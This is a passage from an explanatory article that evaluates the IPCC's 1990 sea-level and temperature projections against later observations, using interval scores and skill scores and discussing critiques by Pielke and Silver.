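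The model's temperature was on average 0.38°C too high over these years, and about 0.33°C of that excess was already there in 1990. Starting the comparison in 1990 removes this earlier error for temperature but not for sea level, because a modelled world that is too warm in 1990 melts too much ice and heats too much water in every later year. This also explains why the projected rate of sea-level rise was furthest from the measured rate at the beginning.

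The omission of aerosols probably caused much of that early excess, so the excess was also largely a forcing error. Correcting the forcing from 1765 onward would therefore probably remove most of the shortfall.

Another possible explanation is that the model's ocean absorbed heat at the wrong rate. The National Academies compared two types of simple ocean model. For doubled carbon dioxide, the type that moves heat down faster gave 20 to 110 cm of thermal expansion by 2100, and the type the IPCC used gave 10 to 50 cm. But because faster uptake also slows surface warming, an ocean that absorbed too much heat would have made the IPCC's sea-level projection too high and its temperature projection too low. Both projections were too high, which suggests that the main cause was too much forcing.

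These calculations are too crude to be conclusive. The constant a combines the effects of warming water, glaciers and two ice sheets, which respond at different speeds, and the total can be right even if the separate parts are wrong. A proper test would rerun the 1990 model with its original ocean and ice settings, using the actual forcing since 1765. No one has done this, although the model is simple enough to run on any laptop.

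## Did the sea rise for the reasons the report gave, and did later reports do better?

The sea has risen partly for reasons other than those the IPCC gave in 1990. The IPCC expected nearly all of the rise to come from warming seawater and melting mountain glaciers, but both have added much less than it projected, while the ice sheets and water from the land have added more. These errors partly cancelled, so the projected total was more accurate than most of its parts. Later IPCC reports had better figures for glaciers, but until 2013 they left out most of the speed-up in ice flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, and two of them projected a rise well below the measured one.

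### How the IPCC arrived at 18 cm

The report's best estimate was that the sea would rise 18.3 cm between 1985 and 2030. Thermal expansion of seawater contributes 10.1 cm of this, mountain glaciers and small ice caps 7.0 cm, and Greenland 1.8 cm. Antarctica lowers the total by 0.6 cm.

The simple climate model already calculated how much the ocean had warmed at each depth, so thermal expansion took only one more step:

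rise = sum over all layers of (α × warming × thickness)

where α is the fraction by which water expands per degree. At 20°C it is about 0.00025, so a layer 100 metres thick grows by 2.5 cm if it warms by 1°C. Water near freezing expands far less. Measurements could hardly check the result in 1990. One of the few long records of the ocean's interior, from a single station in the northeast Pacific, showed expansion of 0.9 mm a year over 27 years, but the IPCC thought such records too short, too noisy and too few for a global estimate.

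For glaciers, Raper and colleagues used a model that treated all the world's glaciers as one mass of ice. Its three settings were the initial volume of the ice, the time the ice takes to adjust to a new climate, and its sensitivity to temperature. They chose values that reproduced the estimated losses of the previous hundred years. They began the run in 1861, so in 1990 the modelled glaciers were still shrinking in response to earlier warming.

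Warrick and Oerlemans gave each ice sheet a single number for how much it changes sea level per degree of warming. For Greenland, they assumed that each degree of local warming adds 0.3 ± 0.2 mm a year to sea level, after subtracting the extra snow that falls in the interior. They also assumed that Greenland warms 1.5 times as fast as the globe, so a degree of global warming adds 0.45 mm a year.

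The report estimated that Antarctica would change sea level by −0.3 ± 0.3 mm a year per degree of warming. Most of the continent is so cold that a few degrees of warming melt hardly any ice at the surface, but warmer air carries more moisture and drops more snow. About 2,200 billion tonnes of snow fall there each year, equivalent to 6 mm of sea level. If snowfall increases by 5% per degree, sea level falls by 0.3 mm a year for each degree. Ice cores supported this reasoning, as did the Antarctic Peninsula, where snowfall had increased as the climate warmed.

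Neither number includes changes in the flow of the ice, which Warrick and Oerlemans wrote "can effectively be ignored" over these time-scales. When the glaciers that carry ice from an ice sheet into the sea speed up, sea level rises even if no extra ice melts on the surface. Warrick and Oerlemans did consider whether Greenland's glaciers might release more icebergs, but concluded that the ice at the front was nearly afloat already and that thinning farther inland was unlikely to affect sea level within a hundred years.

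It was also unclear in 1990 whether Antarctica was gaining or losing ice. Measurements could not reliably detect an imbalance of 20% of the yearly turnover, or about 1.2 mm of sea level a year in either direction. That is as large as many estimates from the time of the total rate of sea-level rise. Yet the report's projected range for Antarctica's contribution to sea level up to 2030 runs only from −0.8 cm to zero, which excludes any net loss of ice.

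### Where the water came from

Scientists can now measure most of the sources of sea-level rise separately. Since the early 2000s, thousands of drifting floats have recorded the temperature of the upper 2,000 metres of the ocean, and satellites have tracked the mass of the ice sheets and of water on land by measuring their gravitational pull. The sea-level budget "closes" if the separate sources add up to the rise that altimeters measure. According to *The budget is closed* (2022), it closes for the period since the 1990s. A little over a third of the rise came from expansion and nearly two-thirds from added water, including groundwater that people had pumped up.

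The measured rates in this table come from the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The projected rates are averages for 1985–2030, a period with nearly the same midpoint as 1993–2018. The fourth column shows the projected rates reduced by 28% to allow for the 1990 model's excess warming since pre-industrial times.

| Source | Projected rise, 1985–2030 (cm), with range | Projected rate (mm a year) | Projected rate, adjusted for measured warming | Measured rate, 1993–2018 |
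|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 10.1 (6.8 to 14.9) | 2.24 | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| Mountain glaciers | 7.0 (2.3 to 10.3) | 1.56 | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| Greenland | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.7) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Antarctica | −0.6 (−0.8 to 0.0) | −0.13 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Water stored on or pumped from land | none projected | – | – | 0.31 |
| Sum of the sources | 18.3 (8.7 to 28.9) | 4.07 | 2.92 | 2.85 |
| Total from altimetry | – | – | – | 3.25 |

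The measured sources fall 0.4 mm a year short of the altimeter total, which is within the margins of error.

The largest error was in the contribution from glaciers. The projected rate is nearly three times the measured rate, and still twice the measured rate after the adjustment for temperature. The 2021 assessment counts glaciers around the edges of Greenland and Antarctica with the ice sheets, but this explains only a little of the difference. In 2025 an international team called GlaMBIE estimated that all glaciers outside the two ice sheets, including those around their edges, had added 0.75 mm a year to sea level since 2000, about half the projected rate.

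The report's projection of thermal expansion was about 70% too high, mostly, it seems, because its model warmed too much. Wigley and Raper (1987), in *Thermal expansion of sea water associated with global warming*, used the same type of model to project 4 to 8 cm of expansion between 1985 and 2025, with 0.6 to 1.0°C of warming. The actual expansion was about 5 cm, with roughly 0.8°C of warming. The simple ocean model therefore did reasonably well when the warming was about right.

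The two figures for Greenland, 0.40 and 0.43, are almost equal, but the projection attributed the whole loss to surface melting. In 2019 an international team led by Andrew Shepherd estimated that Greenland had lost 3,900 billion tonnes of ice since 1992, and that only about half was due to changes at the surface. The other half came from glaciers flowing faster into the sea, which Warrick and Oerlemans had ruled out. Surface loss was therefore about half of what they projected, and faster flow made up the difference.

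Warrick and Oerlemans left water on land out of the projection because they could not tell whether it was raising or lowering the sea. Groundwater pumping had perhaps raised the sea by half a centimetre during the century, while new reservoirs had held back enough water to lower it by either 1.5 or 5.2 cm in fifty years, depending on the estimate. Land water is still among the least certain parts of the sea-level budget. The National Academies quoted an estimate that it slightly lowered the sea between 1993 and 2008.

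### How far the errors cancelled

The 1990 projections for thermal expansion and glaciers were together too high by 1.9 mm a year. Those for the ice sheets and land water were too low by 0.7 mm a year, and another 0.4 mm a year of the measured rise is unexplained. These two amounts offset more than half of the excess in the total. As a result, the best estimate was about 25% too high against the altimeter record, but 60% too high for the four sources it was meant to cover.

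The errors cancel even more completely after the adjustment for temperature. Expansion and glaciers together are still 0.9 too high, but the ice sheets and land water are 0.8 too low, so the projected sum is very close to the measured one. The adjustment is rough because expansion depends on how heat has entered the ocean over many decades, but a more precise adjustment would be unlikely to turn Antarctica's projected gain of ice into a loss.

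Much of this was not apparent in 2007, when the 1990 projection's division between expansion and ice still looked about right. The projection attributed 55% of the rise to expansion. The IPCC's *Total Budget of the Global Mean Sea Level Change*, from its 2007 report, put expansion at 1.6 mm a year for 1993–2003, about half of the measured rise. Researchers then found biases in the instruments that measure ocean temperature and lowered the estimate of expansion, while ice losses increased. In the estimate for 1993–2008 that the National Academies quoted, expansion's share had fallen to 35% and land ice's had risen to 68%.

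### Was a West Antarctic collapse unlikely?

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock far below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. If the ocean melts the shelves from below, the ice behind them flows faster. Warrick and Oerlemans described this mechanism in 1990 but judged rapid disintegration "unlikely within the next century".

Warrick and Oerlemans relied mainly on simulations by Budd and colleagues, in which the ice shelves had to thin 10 to 100 times faster than at present to cause a rapid collapse. With a more realistic rate of thinning for one degree of warming, the simulated sea level rose by only about 0.1 mm a year in the coming decades. They also cited the glaciologist Douglas MacAyeal's estimate of the most extreme response, in which West Antarctica would lower the sea by 10 cm over the first hundred years, because of extra snow, and raise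 it by 40 cm after two hundred. The models behind the simulations did not properly represent ice streams, the fast-moving channels that carry much of the ice to the coast, and Warrick and Oerlemans noted that these could react quickly.

The judgement covers a hundred years, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. There has been no collapse, but ice loss began much sooner than the simulations suggested. In 2018 Shepherd's team estimated that West Antarctica's losses had tripled from 53 billion tonnes a year in the mid-1990s to 159 billion in 2012–2017. The later loss is enough to raise sea level by 0.44 mm a year, more than four times the rate in Budd's realistic case.

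Relatively warm deep water is melting the ice shelves in front of the Pine Island and Thwaites glaciers. Scientists knew of this possibility at the time of the report. The National Academies wrote in 1992 that warmer water under the ice sheet would make it release ice faster, but that the necessary warming would take several hundred years. Scientists still disagree about how much of the warm inflow is due to human influence and how much to natural shifts in the winds. If it is mostly natural, the early models may have misjudged the ice sheet's sensitivity to warming by less than these numbers suggest.

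Antarctic snowfall seems to have increased, as expected. In 2019, Brooke Medley and Elizabeth Thomas used ice cores to estimate that the extra snow had offset about 1 cm of sea-level rise over the twentieth century. Faster ice flow into the sea has since outweighed this effect. Warrick and Oerlemans had good reasons to call a collapse unlikely, but ice flow can raise sea level noticeably without a collapse, and their range for Antarctica excluded that possibility.

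### Why the projections fell

The IPCC's second assessment, completed in 1995, projected about 50 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 in its middle scenario, roughly a quarter less than the 65 cm projected in 1990. Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues, in *Changes in Sea-Level*, attributed the reduction mainly to lower projected temperatures. They wrote that the basic understanding of sea level had not changed, and they again considered it unlikely that a West Antarctic collapse would cause a major rise by 2100.

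Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues tested this projection in 2025 in the journal *Earth's Future*. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the most likely projected rise over thirty years was almost 8 cm, and the measured rise was 9 cm. The projected total was only about a tenth too low, a much smaller error than in the 1990 report. Törnqvist was "quite amazed" at how good such crude models had been.

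But the 1995 report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. If its total was only about 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other sources by at least 1 cm. It also projected too little warming. With the right temperatures, its method would have produced more thermal expansion and glacier melt, so it would have overestimated those two by even more. "Spot on" is a fair description of the total, but that is because too strong a response to warming from the other sources partly offset the underestimates of warming and ice-sheet loss.

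The 2001 report projected a rise of 9 to 88 cm by 2100. Its figures for glaciers were much better than the 1990 report's. The IPCC's *Sea level change due to glaciers and ice caps (mm)* lists a contribution of 16 or 17 mm between 1990 and 2020, depending on the scenario, or about 0.55 mm a year, which matches the measured rate. For 2030 the table lists 23 to 25 mm, about a third of the 70 mm in the 1990 report, although the earlier figure covers five more years.

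The projected total became less accurate when one error was removed, because that error had been cancelling others. According to the IPCC's *Projections of Future Changes in Sea Level*, the 2001 projection included the slow adjustment of the ice sheets to past climate change, but not any speed-up of their glaciers. In that projection, Antarctica was still more likely to gain ice than to lose it.

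In 2007 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the 2001 projections with satellite data from 1993 to 2006. The sea had risen by about 3.3 mm a year, against less than 2 in the central projection, and was close to the top of the projected range. In a 2012 paper that also tested the 2007 projections, they reported a measured rate of 3.2 mm a year, 60% higher than the projected 2.0. They did not correct for drift in the first altimeter in either paper. Doing so reduces the difference to between 30 and 45%, which is still substantial. Ice sheets and land water added about 1 mm a year between 1993 and 2018, enough to account for all or most of the remaining difference.

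### How the IPCC brought ice flow back

| Report | Projected rise by about 2100 (cm) | Scenarios | Treatment of ice-sheet flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31–110 | Business-as-Usual only | ignored |
| 1995 | 13–94 | all six | almost entirely left out |
| 2001 | 9–88 | all | slow adjustment to past climate only |
| 2007 | 18–59 | all six | kept at the rate of 1993–2003 |
| 2013 | 28–98 | all four | allowance for faster flow |
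| 2021 | 28–101 | all five | faster flow included, rapid collapse shown separately |

The ranges start from slightly different points and do not all end in the same year. The 2007 figures are averages for the 2090s, which lowers them by a few centimetres.

The low upper limit of 59 cm in the 2007 report caused much of the trouble. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had sped up by then, but no model could reproduce this, so the IPCC left any further speed-up out of the range and said so. It added that the upper limits would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature. The middle of the range for each scenario was within 10% of the 2001 report's average, but people who saw only the table could easily conclude that the danger had diminished.

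Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's New Estimates for Increased Sea-Level Rise* (2013) recounts that many scientists objected to the omission and to models that underestimated the rise already measured. The IPCC (2010) identified the future flow of the ice sheets as the main source of uncertainty in its 2007 projections. It held a workshop on the subject in Kuala Lumpur and planned a separate chapter on sea level for the next assessment. That assessment, in 2013, allowed for faster flow, and its central estimate for Antarctica changed from a gain of ice to a loss.

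The projections have been fairly stable since. Slangen and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, found good agreement between the median values of the 2013 and 2021 reports. Camargo and colleagues, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, removed most of the natural variability from satellite data and found that recent regional projections agreed with the result, within a 90% margin, over 96% of the ocean. The projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, the reverse of the earlier problem. These later projections have been tested over a much shorter period than those in the 1990 report, so a slowly growing error in the ice-sheet contribution could easily go undetected.

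### Extending the method to 2100

A sea-level forecast that has the right total but the wrong contribution from each source can fail later, because the contributions change at different rates. Suppose a model has glaciers adding 2 mm a year and ice sheets 1 mm, when the true figures are 1 mm and 2 mm. Both totals are 3 mm. If the glacier contribution later halves because the glaciers have shrunk, and the ice-sheet contribution triples, the model gives 1 + 3 = 4 mm a year, while the sea actually rises by 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 mm.

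The 1990 method gave too much weight to mountain glaciers, which will run out of ice, and too little to the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, which won't. By the IPCC's figures, all the mountain glaciers together contained enough ice to raise the sea by about 35 cm, compared with 7 metres for Greenland and 65 metres for Antarctica. According to the 2021 assessment, the ice sheets added 0.7 mm a year to sea level over 1993–2018 as a whole but 1.0 mm a year from 2006 to 2018, while the contributions from thermal expansion and glaciers grew only slightly. A method that overestimated sea-level rise up to 2025 could therefore underestimate the rise to 2100.

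Some researchers responded to the low projections of 2001 and 2007 by projecting the total rise directly, without modelling each source. In 2007 Rahmstorf used the rule described earlier, which ties the total rate of rise to global temperature, to project 50 to 140 cm between 1990 and 2100. Such a rule includes every past source of sea-level rise, even those nobody has modelled. But using it means assuming that the mix of sources will respond to future warming as it did before. Records from a century in which glaciers and thermal expansion dominated can't show how a large ice sheet behaves when it starts to retreat. In 2013 the IPCC had low confidence in projections made this way.

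By 2021, the IPCC's sea-level projections had returned to roughly their 1990 level. The 1990 best estimate of 65 cm is equivalent to about 61 cm above the 1995–2014 average, the baseline the IPCC now uses. The 2021 report's central values for 2100 are 56 cm in its middle scenario and 68 cm in the next one up. In that higher scenario, the ice sheets contribute about a third of the rise, compared with 7% in the 1990 projection to 2030.

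The upper end of the projections has changed more than the middle. For very high emissions, the IPCC now gives a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. It also publishes a separate curve, reaching about 160 cm, that includes ice-sheet processes it considers improbable but cannot rule out. In 1990, Warrick and Oerlemans thought the sea was unlikely to rise more than a metre in the next century.

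## Does an outcome inside the projected range make a forecast accurate?

An outcome inside the projected range is weak evidence of accuracy unless the range was narrow enough that the outcome could easily have fallen outside it. Since 1990 the world has warmed by 0.24°C per decade, inside the 1990 report's range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. The sea has risen by 3.4 cm per decade, inside the range of 3 to 10 cm. But both ranges are wide, both outcomes are near the bottom, and the IPCC never said how likely it thought either range was to contain the outcome.

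### What a range has to state

A testable range needs a period, a set of conditions and a probability. The probability matters because a forecaster who wants to be right nine times in ten must give a wider range than one who wants to be right two times in three. In 2021, for example, the IPCC used the same evidence to give climate sensitivity at least a 66% chance of being between 2.5 and 4°C, and at least a 90% chance of being between 2 and 5°C, a range twice as wide.

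The 1990 summary gave a range for the next century under Business-as-Usual emissions, but no probability that the outcome would fall within it. The IPCC called a rise of about 1°C by 2025 "likely" without defining the word.

The omission may have been deliberate. *Natural Selection of Bad Science. Part II* (2025), an article on Judith Curry's blog, quotes a remark attributed to a modeller who worked on the 1990 report. According to the remark, the IPCC was keen to have probability limits for the sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but the modellers refused because the range was "nothing to do with probability". The quotation is second-hand, but it fits how the range came about. The models all represented clouds crudely in the same way, so they weren't a random sample of possible climates, and the spread of their results couldn't be used to calculate a probability. The modellers could still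 have estimated one using their own judgment, as forecasters in other fields do.

The range also left out uncertainty about forcing. Allowing for forcing a quarter lower or higher than the IPCC's best estimate would have widened the range from 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade to roughly 0.15 to 0.6°C. The IPCC gave a range only for Business-as-Usual, and published just a best estimate for Scenarios B, C and D.

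The summary uses the phrase "uncertainty range" for both temperature and sea level, but the two ranges had different meanings. The edges of the sea-level range combine extreme assumptions about both climate sensitivity and ice, so it should probably have been more likely than the temperature range to contain the outcome.

Since 2001, the IPCC's Working Group I has given such words numerical meanings. "Likely" now means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A statement that uses these terms can still fit different probability curves. RealClimate (2013) draws two such curves for the IPCC's 2007 statement that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the recent warming. Both leave exactly a 10% chance that the human share was below half, but they have different averages and spreads.

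A range is more informative when it comes with a probability. Rice (2025), in *Climate Sensitivity*, notes that the review led by Sherwood gave its range of climate sensitivity a probability of 66% and reported that the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when the reviewers changed their assumptions. Readers can therefore tell how confident the reviewers were and how much that confidence depended on their assumptions.

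### Coverage and sharpness

**Coverage** is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the outcome. If someone issues a hundred 90% ranges, about ninety should contain the outcome. **Sharpness** is how narrow the ranges are. According to *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020), ranges should be as narrow as possible while still containing the outcome about as often as the forecaster says they will.

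With a single forecast, the share of outcomes that fall inside the projected range can only be 0 or 100%. One outcome inside the range is also weak evidence about what probability the forecaster should have stated, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely with a 90% range as with a 66% range (0.90 / 0.66). Distinguishing these two kinds of range reliably takes about fifteen independent forecasts. The 1990 report contains at most seven (global temperature, sea level and five regional temperatures), and they are far from independent because all depend on the same global warming.

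Coverage alone is also easy to cheat. A forecaster who always predicts warming of between −10 and +10°C per decade will have perfect coverage and be of no use to anyone. The **interval score** prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, α is the probability that the outcome falls outside it, and the miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that the penalty for a miss grows with the range's stated probability. For a 66% range, α is 0.34 and each unit of miss adds 5.9 units to the score. For a 90% range, α is 0.10 and each unit adds 20.

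The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a range they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a chance of α/2 that the outcome will be above u. Raising u by a small amount d adds d to the width. It also reduces the penalty by (2/α) × d whenever the outcome is above the range, which happens with probability α/2, so the expected reduction is also d. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by widening the range, and the same argument applies to narrowing it. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper", and *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) credits this score to Gneiting and Raftery.

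### Scoring the warming range

Scoring the 1990 range requires assuming a probability that the outcome would fall inside it, and assuming that a miss was equally likely above or below it. The table gives scores, in °C per decade, for probabilities of 66% and 90%, using the measured trends to 2025 and to 2012, when many of the critical assessments appeared. Both trends come from NASA's current data.

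| Range (°C per decade) | To 2025 (0.24), 66% | To 2025 (0.24), 90% | To 2012 (0.18), 66% | To 2012 (0.18), 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 headline range, 0.2–0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 1990 model curves for the same years, 0.17–0.36 (0.16–0.34 to 2012) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invented narrow range, 0.25–0.35 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| Invented wide range, 0–0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

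With the trend to 2025, the headline range scores 0.30 whatever probability the IPCC meant it to have, because the outcome is inside the range and only the width counts. The unstated probability matters only when the outcome falls outside. In 2012, the outcome missed the range by 0.02°C per decade, which added 0.12 to the score if the IPCC meant 66%, and 0.40 if it meant 90%.

The invented narrow range misses the trend to 2025 by only 0.01°C per decade. Treated as a 66% range, it scores better than the IPCC's range, even though the IPCC's contains the trend. Treated as a 90% range, it ties. It scores much worse with the trend to 2012, which is the risk of being precise. The wide range always contains the observed trend, but it scores badly every time except against the narrow range's worst miss.

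The range from the IPCC's own model curves does better than the headline range in every column. It is narrower and better placed because it describes the first few decades instead of the whole century. Much of the headline range's apparently poor performance in 2012 came from testing it over the wrong period.

The measured trend is too close to the lower edge of the headline range to say confidently that the true trend is inside it. The measurement has a margin of error of about ±0.05°C per decade, so the true trend could be just below the range. If the true trend were 0.19°C per decade, the headline range would score 0.36 or 0.50 instead of 0.30.

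A range of 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade was probably not too wide for a forecast made in 1990. Even for 2016–2025, which is already over, Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming at 0.2 to 0.4°C. Warming is harder to estimate for a single decade than for a longer period, but Forster and colleagues also had three more decades of data than the IPCC had in 1990 and didn't have to guess the emissions.

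### Scoring the sea-level range

The projected sea-level range of 3 to 10 cm per decade contains the measured rate of 3.4 cm, so its score is its width, 7 cm per decade, which is about twice the measured rate. The width of the warming range is 1.25 times the measured warming rate, so the sea-level projection was considerably less precise.

An invented range of 4 to 8 cm would have missed by 0.6 cm. If treated as a 66% range, it scores 7.5, slightly worse than the IPCC's, and if treated as a 90% range, it scores 16. Another invented range, of 0 to 15 cm, scores 15. The model curves for 1993–2025 run from 2.0 to 7.2 cm per decade and score 5.2, again better than the century-long range.

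As with temperature, the sea-level projection would have compared less well with observations at an earlier date, although this was not known at the time. In 2009 the rise appeared to be comfortably inside the range. RealClimate (2009) reported a rise of more than 5 cm in fifteen years, which is at least 3.3 cm per decade. A later correction for drift in the first altimeter put the average rate up to mid-2014 below 3 cm per decade, outside the headline range. Faster rise since then has brought the long-term rate back inside.

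Even the low end of the projected range, 3 cm per decade, excluded a continuation of the previous century's sea-level rise of 1 to 2 cm per decade.

### All four scenarios at once

Counting all four scenarios can make the 1990 report look better. Their best estimates run from about 0.1°C per decade in Scenario D to 0.3°C in Business-as-Usual, whose range extends to 0.5°C. The full span of 0.1 to 0.5°C per decade contains the measured trends to both 2012 and 2025, and its score is 0.40 in both cases.

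A forecast that combines the IPCC's scenarios into one range could hardly have failed. Any warming from 0.35°C to 1.75°C between 1990 and 2025 would have fallen within it. The range did exclude a continuation of the previous century's warming, about 0.05°C per decade, so it has some value as a test. But combining the scenarios also misuses them, because they describe different choices about emissions, and the IPCC did not present them as equally likely guesses about a single future.

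Defenders of the report have sometimes done something similar. Skeptical Science reproduces a letter by scientists who rejected the claim that the world had warmed at half the predicted rate. They wrote that the IPCC had predicted about 0.35 to 0.60°C of warming between 1990 and 2015, and that the actual figure was 0.5°C. The headline Business-as-Usual range gives 0.5 to 1.25°C for those 25 years, and the model curves give about 0.4 to 0.9°C. The letter's range looks like the spread of best estimates across the four scenarios, from D at the bottom to Business-as-Usual at the top. The scientists were right that the claim was false by then, but their range made 0.5°C appear to be in the upper half of the projection, when it was near the bottom of the Business-as-Usual range.

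### Pielke's comparisons

Roger Pielke Jr. compared the IPCC's successive forecasts with observations in a 2008 letter to *Nature Geoscience*. *Real Climate on My Letter to Nature Geosciences* (Pielke, 2008) quotes the letter's conclusion that temperatures were at the low end of the 1990 forecast range and the high end of the 2001 range. For sea level, the 1990 best estimate had been too high and the 2001 projection too low.

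This assessment still holds. The 1990 sea-level estimate is still too high, and the 2001 estimate was too low. Measured warming is still at the low end of the 1990 headline range, about an eighth of the way up, but it is more than a third of the way up the range from the model curves.

In the RealClimate post *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2*, Stefan (2008) objected that Pielke had plotted single lines without the IPCC's uncertainty ranges. If a theory predicts that gravity at some place is 9.84 ± 0.05 m/s², a measured value of 9.81 supports it. The same measurement would refute a prediction of 9.84 ± 0.01, and it could neither support nor refute a prediction with no stated uncertainty.

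That is correct, but a prediction of 9.84 ± 1 would pass the same test despite being too wide to be useful. The interval score penalizes both wide ranges and misses, so lower scores are better. Treated as 90% ranges, the middle one scores 0.10, the narrow one 0.42 and the widest 2.00. Pielke replied that adding the ranges would not have changed the conclusion, which was already about where observations fell within them.

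Pielke's other assessments have held up less well. *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007*, a blog post from January 2008 (Pielke, 2008), showed the 1990 projection reaching about 0.6°C of warming by 2007. Gavin Schmidt objected in the comments that no run with a sensitivity of 2.5°C warmed that fast. Pielke called this a difference of interpretation but accepted that the right figure might be 0.45°C. Over seventeen years, 0.6°C of warming is 0.35°C per decade, and 0.45°C is 0.26°C per decade. The lower rate agrees with the 1990 report's model curve, so Schmidt was right.

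Pielke seems to have still been using the steeper line in 2013, when he put NASA's trend since 1990 at 47% of the 1990 projection and 80% of the 2007 one. If the 2007 projection was the 0.2°C per decade that the IPCC gave for the near term, NASA's trend was 0.16°C and his figure for the 1990 projection must have been 0.34°C. The same trend would have been 53% of the published rate of 0.3°C and about 64% of the model curve. So "about half" fairly described the comparison with the published rate in 2013, but not the comparison with the curve. By 2025 the percentages had risen to 80% for the published rate and about 90% for the curve.

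Pielke also thought the 1995 projection looked "spot on" and the later reports were good too, but suspected the IPCC of fitting its curves to temperatures it had already seen. The 1995, 2001 and 2007 comparisons all included years before publication, which Pielke likened to predicting today's weather at 6 p.m. Pielke's remedy was to start each forecast no earlier than its year of publication. This is a good rule, and the 1990 report meets it most easily.

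Pielke predicted that if temperatures after 2005 ran below the 2007 projection, the IPCC would lower its forecast in the next report. Temperatures did run below the projection, and in 2013 the IPCC lowered its forecast as Pielke predicted, setting its range for 2016–2035 below what its models gave, partly because some of them had warmed faster than the real world. But the first ten of those twenty years were warmer than the middle of the lowered range. Adjusting a forecast to recent data is reasonable in general, but it can go wrong when the recent data are unusually cool.

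### Silver's chapter

The election forecaster Nate Silver tested the IPCC's forecasts in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). *Nate Silver's Climate Chapter and What We Can Learn From It* (dana1981, 2012) recounts that he compared the 1990 projections of roughly 2 to 5°C per century with the warming from 1990 to 2011. He found them somewhat too high and described the Business-as-Usual case as "somewhat too pessimistic". The IPCC revised its forecast to about 1.8°C per century in 1995, and Silver wrote that this version had "done quite well".

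The first judgement is still correct, though by a smaller margin, but the second no longer holds. Measured warming is now equivalent to 2.4°C per century, which is 0.6°C below the 1990 headline rate and 0.6°C above the 1995 one. On these headline rates, the 1990 forecast, which Silver criticised, is now no further off than the 1995 forecast, which he praised. On the rates projected for the first few decades, the 1990 forecast is closer.

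dana1981 objected that the 1995 report gave a spread of 1.6 to 2.5°C between 1990 and 2100, depending on the scenario, and not a single figure. That doesn't rescue it. The spread works out at 0.15 to 0.23°C per decade, and the measured trend is now just above the top.

Silver also wrote that the IPCC "settles on just one forecast that is endorsed by the entire group". The climatologist Michael Mann, writing in HuffPost, called this nonsense. It is wrong for the 1990 report, which gave four scenarios and a range, but the summary led with a single best estimate, and other readers besides Silver have remembered only that. Mann went too far, though, when he denied that Hansen's 1988 projections had overestimated warming. dana1981, who was defending the same models, agreed with Silver that they had.

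### Judging a conditional range on its condition

The main reply to both critics is that the range applied only under the Business-as-Usual scenario, and forcing grew more slowly than that scenario assumed. Stefan took this argument furthest, saying that if a meteorite shower cooled the Earth in the 2040s, a scenario written today would become obsolete rather than wrong. Likewise, Stefan argued, a scenario that contains only greenhouse gases couldn't be verified against a world that also has aerosols.

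Taken literally, this would make the 1990 report impossible to test. It is more useful to calculate what the range would have been under the forcing that occurred. The best estimate then becomes about 0.19°C per decade, and the IPCC's own margins for low and high sensitivity, 30% below and 50% above, give a range of 0.13 to 0.29°C per decade. The measured 0.24°C per decade is in the upper half of that range, and the score is 0.16, about half that of the headline range.

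This is a much better result, but the range uses three decades of information about forcing that the IPCC didn't have in 1990. Its score therefore isn't comparable with the scores of ranges published in advance.

The defenders' figures are also out of date. In 2012 dana1981 calculated that, with the actual greenhouse gases, the 1990 model gave roughly 0.2°C of warming per decade, slightly more than the measured rate. The measured rate has since risen above the model's. dana1981 also attributed the "dramatic shift" that Silver saw in the 1995 forecast to a change in emissions scenarios, but overlooked the IPCC's changes to its treatment of aerosols and the carbon cycle.

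## How are long-range forecasts scored, and would a simpler forecast have done as well?

Forecasters score a long-range forecast by comparing its error with that of a simpler forecast. The 1990 report's best estimate of warming did much better than a forecast of no change. But extending the 1970 to 1990 warming trend in a straight line would have been more accurate than the report's estimate up to 2017 and about as accurate up to 2025. Anyone could have made that forecast in 1990, but the temperature record at the time gave little reason to prefer it to a flat line or a slower trend.

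### Error, bias and skill

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. For 1990 to 2025, the best-estimate curve rises by 0.27°C per decade and NASA's record by 0.24°C, so the error is +0.03°C per decade. Bias is the average error over many forecasts of the same kind. Large errors can average to zero if some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the error of a single forecast can't show whether there is a bias.

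Whether an error of 0.03 is large depends on how hard the forecast was. The skill score measures this against a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (forecast error / reference error)

The errors here are typical sizes, usually root-mean-square errors, so their signs disappear. If the forecast, the reference and the outcome are all straight lines from the same starting point, every error grows in proportion to time. Time then cancels and only the trends matter:

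S = 1 − |f − o| / |r − o|

where f is the forecast trend, r the reference trend and o the observed one. With no change as the reference, the best-estimate curve scores 1 − 0.03/0.24, or 0.88. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

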